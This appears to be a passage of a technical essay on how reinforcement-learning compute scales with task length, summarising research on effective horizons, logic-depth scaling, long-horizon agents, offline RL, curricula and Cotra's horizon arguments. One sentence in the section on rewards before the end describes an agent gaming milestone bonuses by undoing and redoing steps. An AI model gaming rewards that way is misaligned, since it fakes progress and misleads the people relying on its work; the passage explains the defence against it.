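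In the worst case, the amount of random exploration needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Yet RL with random exploration has solved many games. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied why, using 155 simple environments, including Atari games and grid worlds, for which they could compute the complete table. In about two thirds of them, a player could act perfectly by always choosing the move that would lead to the highest average score if all later moves were random. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property but only 15 of the other 51.

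They built a simple algorithm on this observation. From the current position, it tries every sequence of k moves. After each sequence, it finishes the attempt m times with random moves. It keeps the first move of the best sequence, then repeats the process from the next position. If there are A possible moves at each step, their effective horizon is the smallest possible value of k + log_A m, which combines how far ahead the algorithm must search with how many random endings it needs. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is a different quantity, an amount of experience measured in subjective seconds.

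For an attempt of T steps with effective horizon H and A possible moves at each step, the algorithm needs about T² × A^H steps, which grows exponentially with H but only quadratically with T. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula for a 50-step game with three moves gives about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning, each solved this part of Freeway in under 1.5 million.

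Two of their examples separate the effect of delayed reward from that of sparse reward. In the first, as with the lock, only one sequence of moves earns a reward, so the effective horizon is as long as the whole task. In the second, every correct move earns a point, but the player sees the total only at the end. The effective horizon still hardly grows with the length of the task, because one better move raises the average final score by a point. By their formula, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the task's length in the first example and roughly with the square of the length in the second. A late result is therefore much less of an obstacle if it is a detailed score than if it is a pass or fail that almost every attempt fails.

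The effective horizon predicts how algorithms perform in practice better than earlier measures do. Among the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, and for DQN it was 0.74. For the worst-case formula, which depends on the length of the task and the number of moves, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.15. The effective horizon also predicted correctly in 86% of cases whether each algorithm would solve an environment within 5 million steps. It was less successful at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

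*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to games with chance, by giving each move a 25% chance of repeating the previous one. In many of them, it was still enough to play games out with random moves and then plan at most a few steps. The paper introduced an algorithm that works this way and uses a neural network to generalise between states. It matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both had solved, and solved none of those on which both had failed.

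The environments with complete tables lasted only 10 to 200 steps and had at most 18 possible moves, so we can't tell from them how the measure behaves over a month of work. Computing the effective horizon also requires the full table, which nobody has for a software project. The definition doesn't require the endings to be random. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed it in 82 environments with endings played by a pretrained model, and report that it accurately predicted how much starting from that model would help PPO. By this measure, a task of fixed length can have a long effective horizon for an untrained model and a short one for a model that already plays reasonably well.

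## Experiments that lengthen the task for language models

A language model has already learned a great deal from text when RL begins, so results from digit labelling and small games may not carry over to it. Two recent studies lengthened tasks for language models while keeping other features fixed. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how many steps of logic a problem requires and measured how much training a model needed. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) kept the reasoning the same and varied how many actions a task takes. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used simulated robots rather than language models, and tested whether a thousand times more data could make up for the length of a task.

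### Deeper proofs

Wang and colleagues wrote a program, ScaleLogic, that generates logic problems in plain English. Each problem lists facts and rules about a person, such as "Alice has fur" and "if Alice has fur, then Alice is a mammal", and then gives four candidate conclusions. The model has to pick the only one that follows from the facts. The real problems use random five-letter words in place of "fur" and "mammal", so knowing about animals doesn't help.

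The program builds each problem backwards. It starts from a conclusion, adds a rule that would establish it, then adds rules that would establish what that rule needs, and continues for D levels, where D is the depth of the proof. It does this for all four candidates, then spoils three of them by removing or altering one randomly chosen fact or rule in each. Because the damage can be anywhere, the model may have to trace a whole proof to find it. Each attempt ends in a single verdict, whatever the depth.

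The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each depth D, the researchers trained a separate copy on problems spread evenly from depth 1 to D, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They counted the training steps until the model answered 90% of unseen problems correctly. Each step updated the model once, using eight attempts at each of 256 problems.

The number of training steps grew as D^γ. The researchers measured γ for five kinds of logic, each adding a logical word to the one before.

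| Logic | γ | Steps when depth doubles | Steps when depth rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | × 2.1 | × 11 |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | × 3.2 | × 47 |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | × 3.4 | × 59 |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | × 4.3 | × 130 |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | × 6.1 | × 400 |

With if-then rules, the model needed 12 steps at depth 16 and 80 steps at depth 96. With the full logic, it needed 98 steps at depth 8 and 414 at depth 14. The tenfold figures are extrapolations, since the depths span a factor of six for if-then rules and only 3.5 for the full logic.

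Every training step uses the same number of attempts, so γ also describes how the total number of attempts grows with depth. Cotra's formula holds that total constant as tasks lengthen. Here it rose in proportion to depth in the easiest case and much faster in the others. Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment found slower growth, with a fixed amount plus a part proportional to the horizon.

The richer logics probably take more training because each extra level adds more to check. An if-then proof is a single chain, so each extra level adds one link. A rule with "and" applies only once two things are established, while a rule with "or" leaves several possibilities open until other facts rule them out. Longer prompts don't explain the difference. The if-then problems at depth 96 were about 3,000 tokens long and took 80 steps to learn, while the full-logic problems at depth 8 were 744 tokens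 long and took 98.

The researchers also padded if-then rules with phrases like "and True" and "or False", which add logical words but nothing to prove. The exponent hardly changed, from 1.06 without the padding to 0.98 with it.

A power law fitted the results better than exponential growth did for all five logics. This is encouraging, because a search for one correct sequence of actions can take exponentially longer as the sequence grows. But these problems largely avoid that kind of search, because a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time and the training set includes shallow problems that the model can already solve. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which every early attempt fails.

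### From training steps to FLOP

Counting training steps understates the growth in compute, because deeper problems have longer prompts and models often learn to write longer answers. For instance, the average answer on the full logic at depth 8 grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training. Wang and colleagues therefore also estimated FLOP from the number of tokens generated and used in updates.

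| Logic | Exponent for generated tokens | Exponent for FLOP | FLOP when depth doubles | FLOP when depth rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 1.44 | × 2.7 | × 28 |
| Adding "and" | 2.06 | 2.26 | × 4.8 | × 180 |
| Adding "not" | 2.12 | 2.26 | × 4.8 | × 180 |
| Adding "or" | 2.42 | 2.62 | × 6.1 | × 420 |
| Adding "for all" | 2.97 | 3.12 | × 8.7 | × 1,300 |

The estimates leave out attention, so the true exponents may be slightly higher.

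Most of the increase in compute comes from needing more attempts. With the full logic, compute per training step grows roughly as the square root of depth, since the two exponents differ by 0.52. At ten times the depth, each step takes about 3.3 times as much compute, but training requires 400 times as many steps. If the number of attempts stayed constant, as in Cotra's formula, total compute would rise only 3.3-fold.

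This comparison isolates reasoning depth fairly well but doesn't isolate length, because a deeper proof is harder as well as longer. The long tasks that matter most to forecasters, such as research and complex debugging, are also deep.

A difference in exponent has an enormous effect over a large range of depths. If answers averaged 3,500 tokens, the run at depth 8 took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining. Extrapolating to a problem 100 times deeper, which no experiment has come close to testing, gives 3 × 10²¹ FLOP if compute grows in proportion to depth, but 5 × 10²⁵ if it grows as depth to the power 3.12.

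### The order of training

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the same problems but changed the order in which they trained the model on them. They used the logic with "and", and repeated each run three times. One group of models trained only on problems of the full depth D, and another on the even mix of depths used in the main experiment. A third followed a curriculum that began with depths up to 8 and added four more levels whenever the model got 70% of recent training problems right.

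| Training order | γ | Steps when depth doubles | Steps when depth rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | × 2.5 | × 21 |
| Even mix of depths | 1.70 | × 3.2 | × 50 |
| Hardest problems only | 2.36 | × 5.1 | × 230 |

Training only on the hardest problems comes closest to the situation premise 4 describes, in which a model has to learn from long trials. Some of its disadvantage could come from the test, because the researchers normally drew test problems from the same range of depths as the training problems. Models trained only on the hardest problems may therefore have had to reach 90% on a harder test.

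The training records suggest another reason. Models usually began to improve when they started writing long chains of reasoning. With the curriculum, this happened at about the same stage of training whatever the final depth, but with the other two orders it happened later as the depth increased. Wang and colleagues suspect that shallow problems let a model learn useful patterns of reasoning that it can then extend, but they leave the explanation to future work. An earlier study, *h1*, used a similar schedule on chains of simple problems.

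The curriculum also lowered the exponent for the full logic from 2.60 to 2.30, which would halve the training steps needed at ten times the depth. The exponent also depended on the algorithm. On problems with "and", it was 2.05 for plain GRPO, 1.70 for DAPO and 1.65 for another variant.

Models could also solve some problems deeper than any they had trained on. With the full logic, a model trained to depth 14 still got about 40% right at depth 28, where guessing would score 25%. Models trained to depths 12 and 14 both fell to chance at about three times their training depth. Answers in these tests could be up to 32,768 tokens long, four times the training limit, so that the models wouldn't run out of room. Training to a greater depth extended the range roughly in proportion, but no model learned a procedure that worked at every depth.

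Frequent feedback taught the model to solve logic problems efficiently but made it worse at mathematics and science. Wang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to imitate 100,000 correct proofs, which gave it feedback on every token. After two passes through the proofs, it scored 97% on new logic problems, compared with 90% for RL on a similar number of attempts. But its average score on eight mathematics and science tests fell from 49% to 24%, while RL raised it to 56%. A developer who wants one narrow skill might accept that loss, but it would defeat the purpose of training a general assistant.

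### More actions with the same reasoning

Kim and colleagues tried to lengthen tasks without making the reasoning harder. Their agents applied the same decision rules at every length, and only the number of actions needed for success changed. The tasks included Sudoku, where more empty cells require more moves, and Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle where the player moves parked cars to let one out. They also tested their remedies on web navigation.

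Length alone made training unstable. Agents improved steadily on the shorter versions, but their performance collapsed during training on the longer ones, according to *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study by the research search service WisPaper. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions and of assigning credit within them.

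The two problems make each other worse. Training on a failed attempt penalizes its correct actions as well as its mistakes. Correct actions also appear in every success, so the mistaken penalties average out over enough attempts. But successes are rare on long tasks, and with few of them in each update, the model may get worse before the penalties average out.

Kim and colleagues found two remedies. One was to let the agent bundle several actions into a single turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. The other was to break the goal into subgoals, such as completing one of the grid's nine boxes. Both made training more stable and improved performance on long tasks. WisPaper adds that bundling worked better when the model chose how many actions to combine than when the number was fixed.

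Bundling several cells into one decision doesn't by itself make success more likely. An agent that fills 45 cells three at a time makes only 15 decisions, but it still has to get all 45 cells right, so its chance of solving the puzzle stays the same unless it becomes more reliable on each cell. Bundling may help by letting the agent work out related cells together, or by reducing the number of turns across which training has to assign credit.

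Rewarding subgoals gives an agent far more successes to learn from. An agent that fills each Sudoku cell correctly 95% of the time completes all 45 in 10% of attempts, but gets any given group of five right 77% of the time. Rewarding each group also shows roughly where a failed attempt went wrong. This works well in Sudoku because a program can check each box against the solution. It would be harder to do for a business plan, where nobody knows which early results lead to success.

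The study's most surprising result was that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training. In an example from WisPaper, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. Reliability per action could explain this. An agent that fills each cell correctly 98.5% of the time would solve about 74% of puzzles with 20 empty cells, 64% of those with 30, and 51% of those with 45. Training on short puzzles improves performance on long ones if it raises that reliability and the longer puzzles need the same skills.

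According to WisPaper, the agents struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique they hadn't seen in training. Training on short tasks can therefore teach a model to keep doing the same thing for longer, but not necessarily to do the new things that a longer project requires.

Transfer to longer tasks can also fail badly. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned by imitation to complete every four-step task in the test, but it succeeded on only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when the researchers gave it a correct history, it chose the right action after the fourth stage only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in 16-step tasks. Four more actions at 69% reliability would give a success rate of about 23%, close to the measured 25%. The model's reliability per action fell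 as the task lengthened, possibly because it had more history to keep track of. Models trained directly on the longer tasks did better.

### Changing the algorithm for long Sudoku

*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later Sudoku experiment, compared RL with evolution strategies, another way of learning from rewards. Evolution strategies make small random changes to all of a model's parameters, test each altered copy, and move the parameters towards the copies that scored well. This is close to the situation in Cotra's definition of effective horizon length, where someone has to judge whether a small change to a model helps.

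The experiment compared RL with evolution strategies, using the same amount of compute for each, on puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only at the end. The two methods performed similarly with 5 and 10 empty cells, but with 15, evolution strategies did better by 12.5 percentage points. The test set had only 32 puzzles at each length, so that gap amounts to about four puzzles.

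The researchers offer a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. The usual RL update sums one term per action and multiplies the total by the final reward. If the terms are roughly independent, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies draw one random change for the whole attempt, so their estimate contains no such sum. The argument assumes that the final reward depends only weakly on any single action and varies about as much under both methods. Long tasks can still be difficult for evolution strategies. Zheng and colleagues found that the difference in reward between altered copies shrank as the puzzles got harder, which makes good changes harder to recognise.

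### A thousand times more data

Park and colleagues studied offline RL, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and never tries anything itself. This makes it easy to test whether more data solves the problem. They chose four difficult simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm had to move eight cubes into position, and in another, a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze. In the other two, a robot arm had to press buttons to solve a puzzle in which each press changes several lights. The algorithm was rewarded only for reaching a given goal from a given starting point.

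Each algorithm trained on up to 1 billion recorded steps, a thousand times more than is usual in this field. To rule out other causes of failure, the researchers supplied exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals unlike those in the recordings. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. In many cases, performance stopped improving well below 100% even as data increased.

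Larger networks didn't fix this. One with 591 million parameters, 35 times the size of the standard network, took eight days to train. It did somewhat better on some tasks but still failed on the one with eight cubes. Changes to the architecture, the learning rate and other settings didn't help much either. The same methods worked on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using recordings produced in the same way, so the recordings were probably adequate.

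### How errors in value estimates accumulate

Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how these algorithms estimate value, the total reward that an action will eventually lead to. The standard method estimates an action's value before the outcome is known, by adding the next reward to its own estimate of the value of what follows. That second estimate depends in the same way on the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. A systematic error in one estimate therefore passes back to all the earlier ones, and each step can add a further error.

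Suppose each estimate adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. Over 4,096 steps, the total error reaches about 410. An algorithm that uses n-step returns instead adds up the actual rewards for n steps before relying on an estimate. If n is 64, it needs only 64 estimates to cover the 4,096 steps, and the same error per estimate adds up to 6.4.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated combination lock, which is a row of positions with two moves available at each. The right move advances the player by one position, and the wrong one sends the player back to the start. Every step costs one point until the player reaches the end. The researchers compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks with between 256 and 4,096 positions.

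The one-step version got worse faster as the lock got longer. Both versions matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, as they would if they accumulated backwards. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all, whereas the 64-step version did much better with the default network size.

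The lock also shows why such errors do so much damage. At the first position, a wrong move wastes one step, so the right move is worth only one point more than the wrong one, while both are worth around −4,096 in the longest lock. The algorithm has to detect that one-point difference where its accumulated errors are largest. It can still choose correctly if the errors are the same for both moves, but this isn't guaranteed.

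### Shorter horizons for robots

N-step returns also substantially improved one of the standard methods on many of the robot tasks, with a network of the same size. But a second difficulty remained, because even with perfect value estimates, a network must learn which immediate movement serves a distant goal. In a maze, the right movement depends on the whole layout.

The researchers therefore divided the decision between two networks, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that chooses movements to reach it. This helped on a different set of tasks, and on the eight-cube task no method succeeded without it. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It proposes several subgoals similar to those in the recordings, estimates the value of each over many steps at a time, and picks the best. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks.

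No method mastered all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data. Park and colleagues say their two-level approach reduces the accumulation of errors but doesn't eliminate it, and they ask whether a simple method could extend to many levels. Their n-step methods also assume that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches. Where it isn't, adding up the recorded rewards gives a misleading estimate of what better behaviour could achieve.

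Factors other than distance to the goal may also affect performance. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained by imitation to reach distant goals became worse at reaching nearby ones, while those trained by RL declined less. The experiments also mixed in unrelated goals to test another possible cause, a weaker connection between a recorded action and its supposed goal. Overall, performance didn't simply worsen with distance. The paper hypothesizes that performance depends on how much an action reveals about the goal. For example, a single step towards a distant city looks much like a step towards many other places.

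### A higher price or a failure

In the logic experiments, Wang and colleagues' model eventually reached 90% accuracy at every depth they tried, so they could measure how much more training each additional level required. Park and colleagues come closer to showing a failure that more compute doesn't fix, because the standard methods still failed when given a thousand times more data or a much larger network. They can't rule out that an even larger network, trained more slowly, would succeed. They count a method as failing to scale if it doesn't work within a practical amount of compute.

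The training collapse that Kim and colleagues report is harder to classify. If the cause is noisy credit, a developer could stabilize training by averaging over more attempts before each update, which would take more compute. If the cause is that the model almost never succeeds, the number of attempts needed could grow exponentially with task length, and the compute required would soon become impractical. We can't tell from a failure with one set-up how much compute would be enough.

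Changing the training method made a large difference in all three studies. Extrapolation suggests that at ten times the depth, the logic curriculum would need about a tenth as much additional training as training on only the hardest problems. Park and colleagues got better results by using n-step returns, without enlarging the network. This is a problem for any forecast that multiplies compute by task length, because the right multiplier also depends on the training method.

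Park and colleagues' explanation applies only partly to language models. GRPO uses the actual result of a finished attempt, so it doesn't build one value estimate on another, though it is still subject to the noise described earlier. But developers have recently begun to use PPO for agents that take many turns, and PPO trains a second model to estimate values along the way. If that model learns from its own estimates for later steps, errors can accumulate as Park and colleagues describe. Relying more on actual results reduces this problem but leaves more noise to average out.

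Model size is another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues repeated the main experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters and found slightly lower exponents, ranging from 0.99 to 2.53 instead of 1.05 to 2.60. For the logic with "and", the exponent fell from 1.67 to 1.52, so a tenfold increase in depth would multiply the training steps by 33 instead of 47. A smaller model from another family, with 3 billion parameters, had even lower exponents on the three simplest logics, so size doesn't account for all the variation.

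The researchers also gave the full-logic problems to six larger models without training them on such problems. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance by depth 8, while a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was still above chance at depth 32. Stronger models can therefore do better than chance on much deeper problems before any such training, but these tests don't show how steeply the compute needed to train them would rise at greater depths.

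Wang and colleagues' training limit of 8,192 tokens per answer corresponds to about 27 subjective minutes, which is near the bottom of Cotra's medium range. Their logic problems also state every fact the model needs, and a program can check the answer with certainty. A month of research involves discovering the relevant facts, and the result may depend partly on luck. Real work can be easier to learn from in one respect, because faulty code often produces an error message and a wrong inference in a logic problem does not.

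Training on artificial problems can still improve performance on other kinds of problems. RL on the full logic at depth 14 raised Qwen3-4B's average on the eight mathematics and science tests from 49% to 60%, while training on if-then rules raised it only to about 52%, even at much greater depths. The kind of logic therefore affected the model's wider ability more than the number of steps did. The model also scored higher when the researchers rewarded correct answers than when they gave rewards at random, so the improvement didn't come from RL alone.

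## Ways to learn long tasks without training mainly on long tasks

Cotra herself gave several reasons to doubt premise 4, which says that a model must learn the valuable abilities mainly from long trials.

One way is to learn from people, who can often judge a step before its consequences arrive. Small children do their homework and brush their teeth to please adults, who know that these habits will help them years later. An overseer could likewise reward a model for a sensible first week of a project, or the model could learn to imitate the steps in an expert's records. The feedback then comes quickly even though it reflects distant consequences. This works only if the overseer or the expert knows which steps lead to good results.

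A developer could also teach a model short steps of reasoning. Someone deciding whether to sell a company might reason that it has no way to find new users, so it isn't worth more than the offer, so the offer is good. The model could chain thousands of such steps to reach a decision, and the developer could then train it to give that decision directly. Cotra compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, which searches through many possible moves and trains its network to pick the move that the search favoured.

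Some short-horizon skills might extend to longer tasks without further training. A large model that practises sums with more and more digits may learn the rules of arithmetic, because that is the most natural way to get every sum right. It might then handle numbers far longer than any it was trained on. People plan for outcomes more than a generation away, although natural selection gave their ancestors feedback only once per generation.

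Some valuable work also comes in short pieces. A venture capitalist spends hours or days studying each new company before deciding whether to invest, and a model could do that part of the job while people managed the long-term relationships. Cotra expected the tools and know-how for all this to take years to build. She thought reducing horizons to a few subjective minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

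### Averages over short and long examples

Cotra's remaining reason is that long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. She imagines an agent that controls a body with many joints and earns a reward only for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is complicated, but the agent sees the effect of each movement at once. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per example, but there is only one fact to learn. If the agent needs N examples of the short kind and M of the long kind, the average horizon is roughly:

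(N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

| Mix | N | M | Average horizon | Share of all steps spent on long examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long example in a million | 999,999 | 1 | 1.01 steps | 1% |
| One long example in a hundred | 99 | 1 | 101 steps | 99% |

In the second mix, the average example is a hundred times shorter than the long task, yet almost all the compute still goes to the long examples. They take up a small share of the compute only when they are much rarer than one in 10,000. For a task that lasts a subjective year, they must be much rarer than one in 30 million.

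Cotra's real example is OpenAI's Dota 2 system. She estimates that a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, less than half of OpenAI's own figure, and that the system's horizon was about 2 minutes. The system still beat strong human players, largely because its superb fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. Cotra thinks it may have used fewer parameters for strategy and so needed fewer long examples, but she notes that it is very hard to tell how much of a network serves a particular skill. The example is less encouraging for work such as running a company, where quick reflexes can't make up for a poor strategy.

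In a related argument, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that a developer could train a language model almost entirely on next-word prediction and then briefly on the long task that matters, with negligible extra compute. The average training horizon would stay short even though the final task was long.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, each of which counts as a trial of 0.2 subjective seconds. If DeepSeek then trained it on 10,000 month-long attempts of 13 million tokens each, the average horizon would still be 0.2 seconds, and the attempts would add only about 0.5% to the pretraining compute, not counting attention. A hundred million such attempts would add about 50 times the pretraining compute. Shah's argument therefore depends on a well-pretrained model needing few long attempts. He was not certain of this, and gave a 30% probability to short horizons and 40%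 to medium ones.

Cotra described three views of what the average horizon might be when training mixes short and long tasks. In one, which is close to Shah's, the model learns nearly everything from prediction, so the average horizon is short. In another, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must consist of key long-horizon behaviour, such as learning a complex new skill over months, and that part accounts for nearly all the compute.

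The third view is a compromise in which a fraction q of the data has a horizon of 1 second, a fraction q of what remains has a horizon of 10 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. With q = 0.2, the average horizon is 4.4 subjective years. With q = 0.8 it is 15 minutes, and by the same rule q = 0.9 would make it about 9 seconds. At q = 0.8, only one example in two million has the longest horizon, but those examples use over half the compute. Cotra favoured the second view at the start of her investigation but ended it very unsure which was right. She thought differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

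### Learning from records

Of the substitutes for long attempts, training on written records of long work takes the least compute, because a model learning to predict the log of a month-long project is still corrected on every token.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much such records matter. They trained a model from scratch so that they knew everything in its training data. The tasks were like crafting in a video game, where the model combined ingredients into new items, and those into further items, until it had made the target. The records for short tasks covered 1 to 5 steps, those for middle tasks 6 to 8, and those for long tasks 9 or more. The table gives the share of test tasks that the model completed at least once in eight tries.

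| Training records | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle records | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Short and middle, plus 5% of the long records | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| Short and middle, plus 50% of the long records | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The model learned almost nothing about longer tasks from short records alone, but adding a few longer records helped a great deal. This partly supports both sides, since the model needed some long examples, though it didn't need to train mainly on them. But the individual figures are erratic. With all the middle records and no long ones, the model's average success on middle tasks was 88%, and adding 5% of the long records cut it to 42%. A pretrained language model also starts with far more knowledge than this one did, and may need fewer long examples or none.

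The quality of the records mattered too. Men and colleagues wrote out the same tasks in several styles, some with careful reasoning and the best actions, others with hasty reasoning and poor actions. When they mixed four good styles with eight bad ones, the model still completed some short tasks but failed nearly all the others. Real records of long work contain many mistakes, while published ones often omit both the mistakes and the reasons for correcting them. For some work, such as founding a company in a new industry, there may be no useful record.

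The same study offers some support for Cotra's idea of composing short steps of reasoning. One version of the model chose each action directly, while another first wrote out which items it needed and how to make them. Writing out the reasoning took more tokens, but it raised average success by 9 percentage points on short tasks and by 46 on long ones.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer without good human records can use records generated by a stronger model instead. KLong, the agent that reproduces published research, gained 17 of its 24 points by imitating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other 7 from RL.

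Claude's attempts were too long for the agent to process at once, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the instructions and the part in which Claude read the paper, so the agent always had the project's context. The finished agent averaged 63 out of 100 on a test of 20 papers, compared with Claude's 70, but scored higher than Claude on eight of them. Its gains on other kinds of work were small. The RL stage raised its success rate at repairing software from 60.8% to 62.8%, and it solved eight of 48 hard command-line tasks instead of seven.

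A model can learn a long task by imitating an expert, but a single mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, and it may then go wrong at every later step. Theorists therefore thought that the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number need not grow at all if three conditions hold. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is, the learner must be able to represent the expert's way of acting, and the set of possible ways of acting must not become harder to learn from as the task lengthens. The last condition might hold for a project that uses the same habits throughout, but not for one that calls for new knowledge every week.

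Training a model to copy an expert's finished attempts shows it only what the expert did. In the method that DeepSeek used to merge its specialists, a weaker student model makes its own attempts and learns from a stronger teacher's guidance on them, including after mistakes. Men and colleagues found that, with an ideal teacher, this method worked on longer tasks and after poorer pretraining than GRPO did. When the teacher relied on recipes that were new to the student, the training damaged what the student had already learned without fully teaching it those recipes.

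Imitation takes little compute only because someone has already spent the compute to train the teacher. A company building the most capable model in the world has no stronger one to copy, so imitation can't explain how the first model learns to run a year-long project. But later models can imitate the first, so the industry may need to spend the compute for that learning only once.

### Rewards before the end

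If nobody has a record to copy, a developer can reward progress along the way. An agent that earns a bonus for each milestone may learn to collect bonuses instead of finishing the task, for example by undoing a step and doing it again. A technique called potential-based reward shaping prevents this. The developer assigns each state s a score Φ(s) for how close it is to the goal, and at each step adds the following to the ordinary reward:

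γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose a task has five milestones, Φ is the fraction completed, and γ is 1. Completing a milestone adds 0.2 to the reward and undoing it subtracts 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly doing both. On any route, the bonuses add up to the final value of Φ minus its starting value. The best way to do the task therefore stays the same, but the agent gets feedback much earlier. For most real work, though, nobody knows the right values of Φ.

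Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a looser version at Google DeepMind, without the full guarantee. On website tasks, even Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its attempts, often by repeating the same useless actions. The researchers divided each task into milestones and rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, for reaching them as well as for finishing. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier method for open models, which also used RL but without these milestones, achieved 38.4%. Comparing against that result gives a better idea of what the milestones added, though the earlier method started from a different model.

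The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, to judge the milestones, which can add a lot of compute. If a judge has ten times as many parameters as the agent and reads each attempt once, it uses 20 FLOP per token for every parameter of the agent, compared with 8 for generating the attempt and learning from it. The total is then 3.5 times what it would be without a judge. The milestones would still save compute if they reduced the number of attempts needed by more than a factor of 3.5. *HIPIF* (2026), another study of agents for long tasks, notes that many such methods depend on extra models or on expert attempts at the particular task, which makes them harder to apply to other tasks.

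A developer who can't specify milestones can instead use a second model to estimate an unfinished attempt's chance of success. If the estimate drops from 40% to 25% after the agent deletes a file, the deletion was probably a mistake, and the agent can learn this without finishing the attempt.

Cotra points out that judging may be easier than doing, so the estimator could be much smaller than the agent. In her formula, the number of trials needed grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a model with a thousandth as many parameters needs about 250 times fewer trials. The developer would then need relatively few full-length attempts to train the estimator, and could use the estimator to train the agent on shorter stretches of work.

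Value estimates are hard to learn in practice. *HiMAC* (2026) describes accurate value estimation for language agents with sparse rewards as notorious for needing a lot of data, and says it tends to break down during training. An estimator also has to learn from some finished attempts, or from people's guesses about how attempts would finish, so it reduces the number of long trials needed but doesn't eliminate them.

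### Why a curriculum helps

A curriculum moves from short versions of a task to longer ones, and it doesn't need a teacher or a way to grade unfinished work. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) worked out why this can take much less compute than training on the longest version from the start.

They built long problems by chaining school mathematics questions, so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. The model received a reward only if its final answer was right. They describe its chance of getting a chain of h questions right as:

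s = (p × σ₁) × (p × σ₂) × … × (p × σₕ)

Here p is the chance of solving a single question and σⱼ (sigma) is the chance of handling whatever becomes harder at position j, such as keeping track of earlier answers. At the first position there is nothing to keep track of, so σ₁ is 1. Before training, the model solved 83% of single questions. If chaining had added no difficulty, it would have solved 69% of pairs, but it solved only 35%. σ₂ was therefore about 0.5, so keeping track was a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

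When a developer trains only on chains of H questions, the model learns what to do only from successful attempts. The signal-to-noise ratio of a batch of N attempts is therefore proportional to N × s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. If the model gets each question right half the time, every added question halves s, and the developer needs a batch twice as large to keep the same ratio. The required batch size therefore grows exponentially with H.

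With a curriculum, the model masters chains of one question, then two, then three, so at each stage it only has to learn the newest position. To have a 50% chance of completing all H questions, it must get each position wrong no more than about 0.69/H of the time. Mistakes are therefore rare near the end of a stage, but the number of attempts the developer needs to see one is about H/0.69, which grows only in proportion to H.

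| Questions in the chain | Attempts per success, training directly | Attempts per mistake, at the end of a curriculum stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 14 |
| 20 | 1 million | 29 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 144 |

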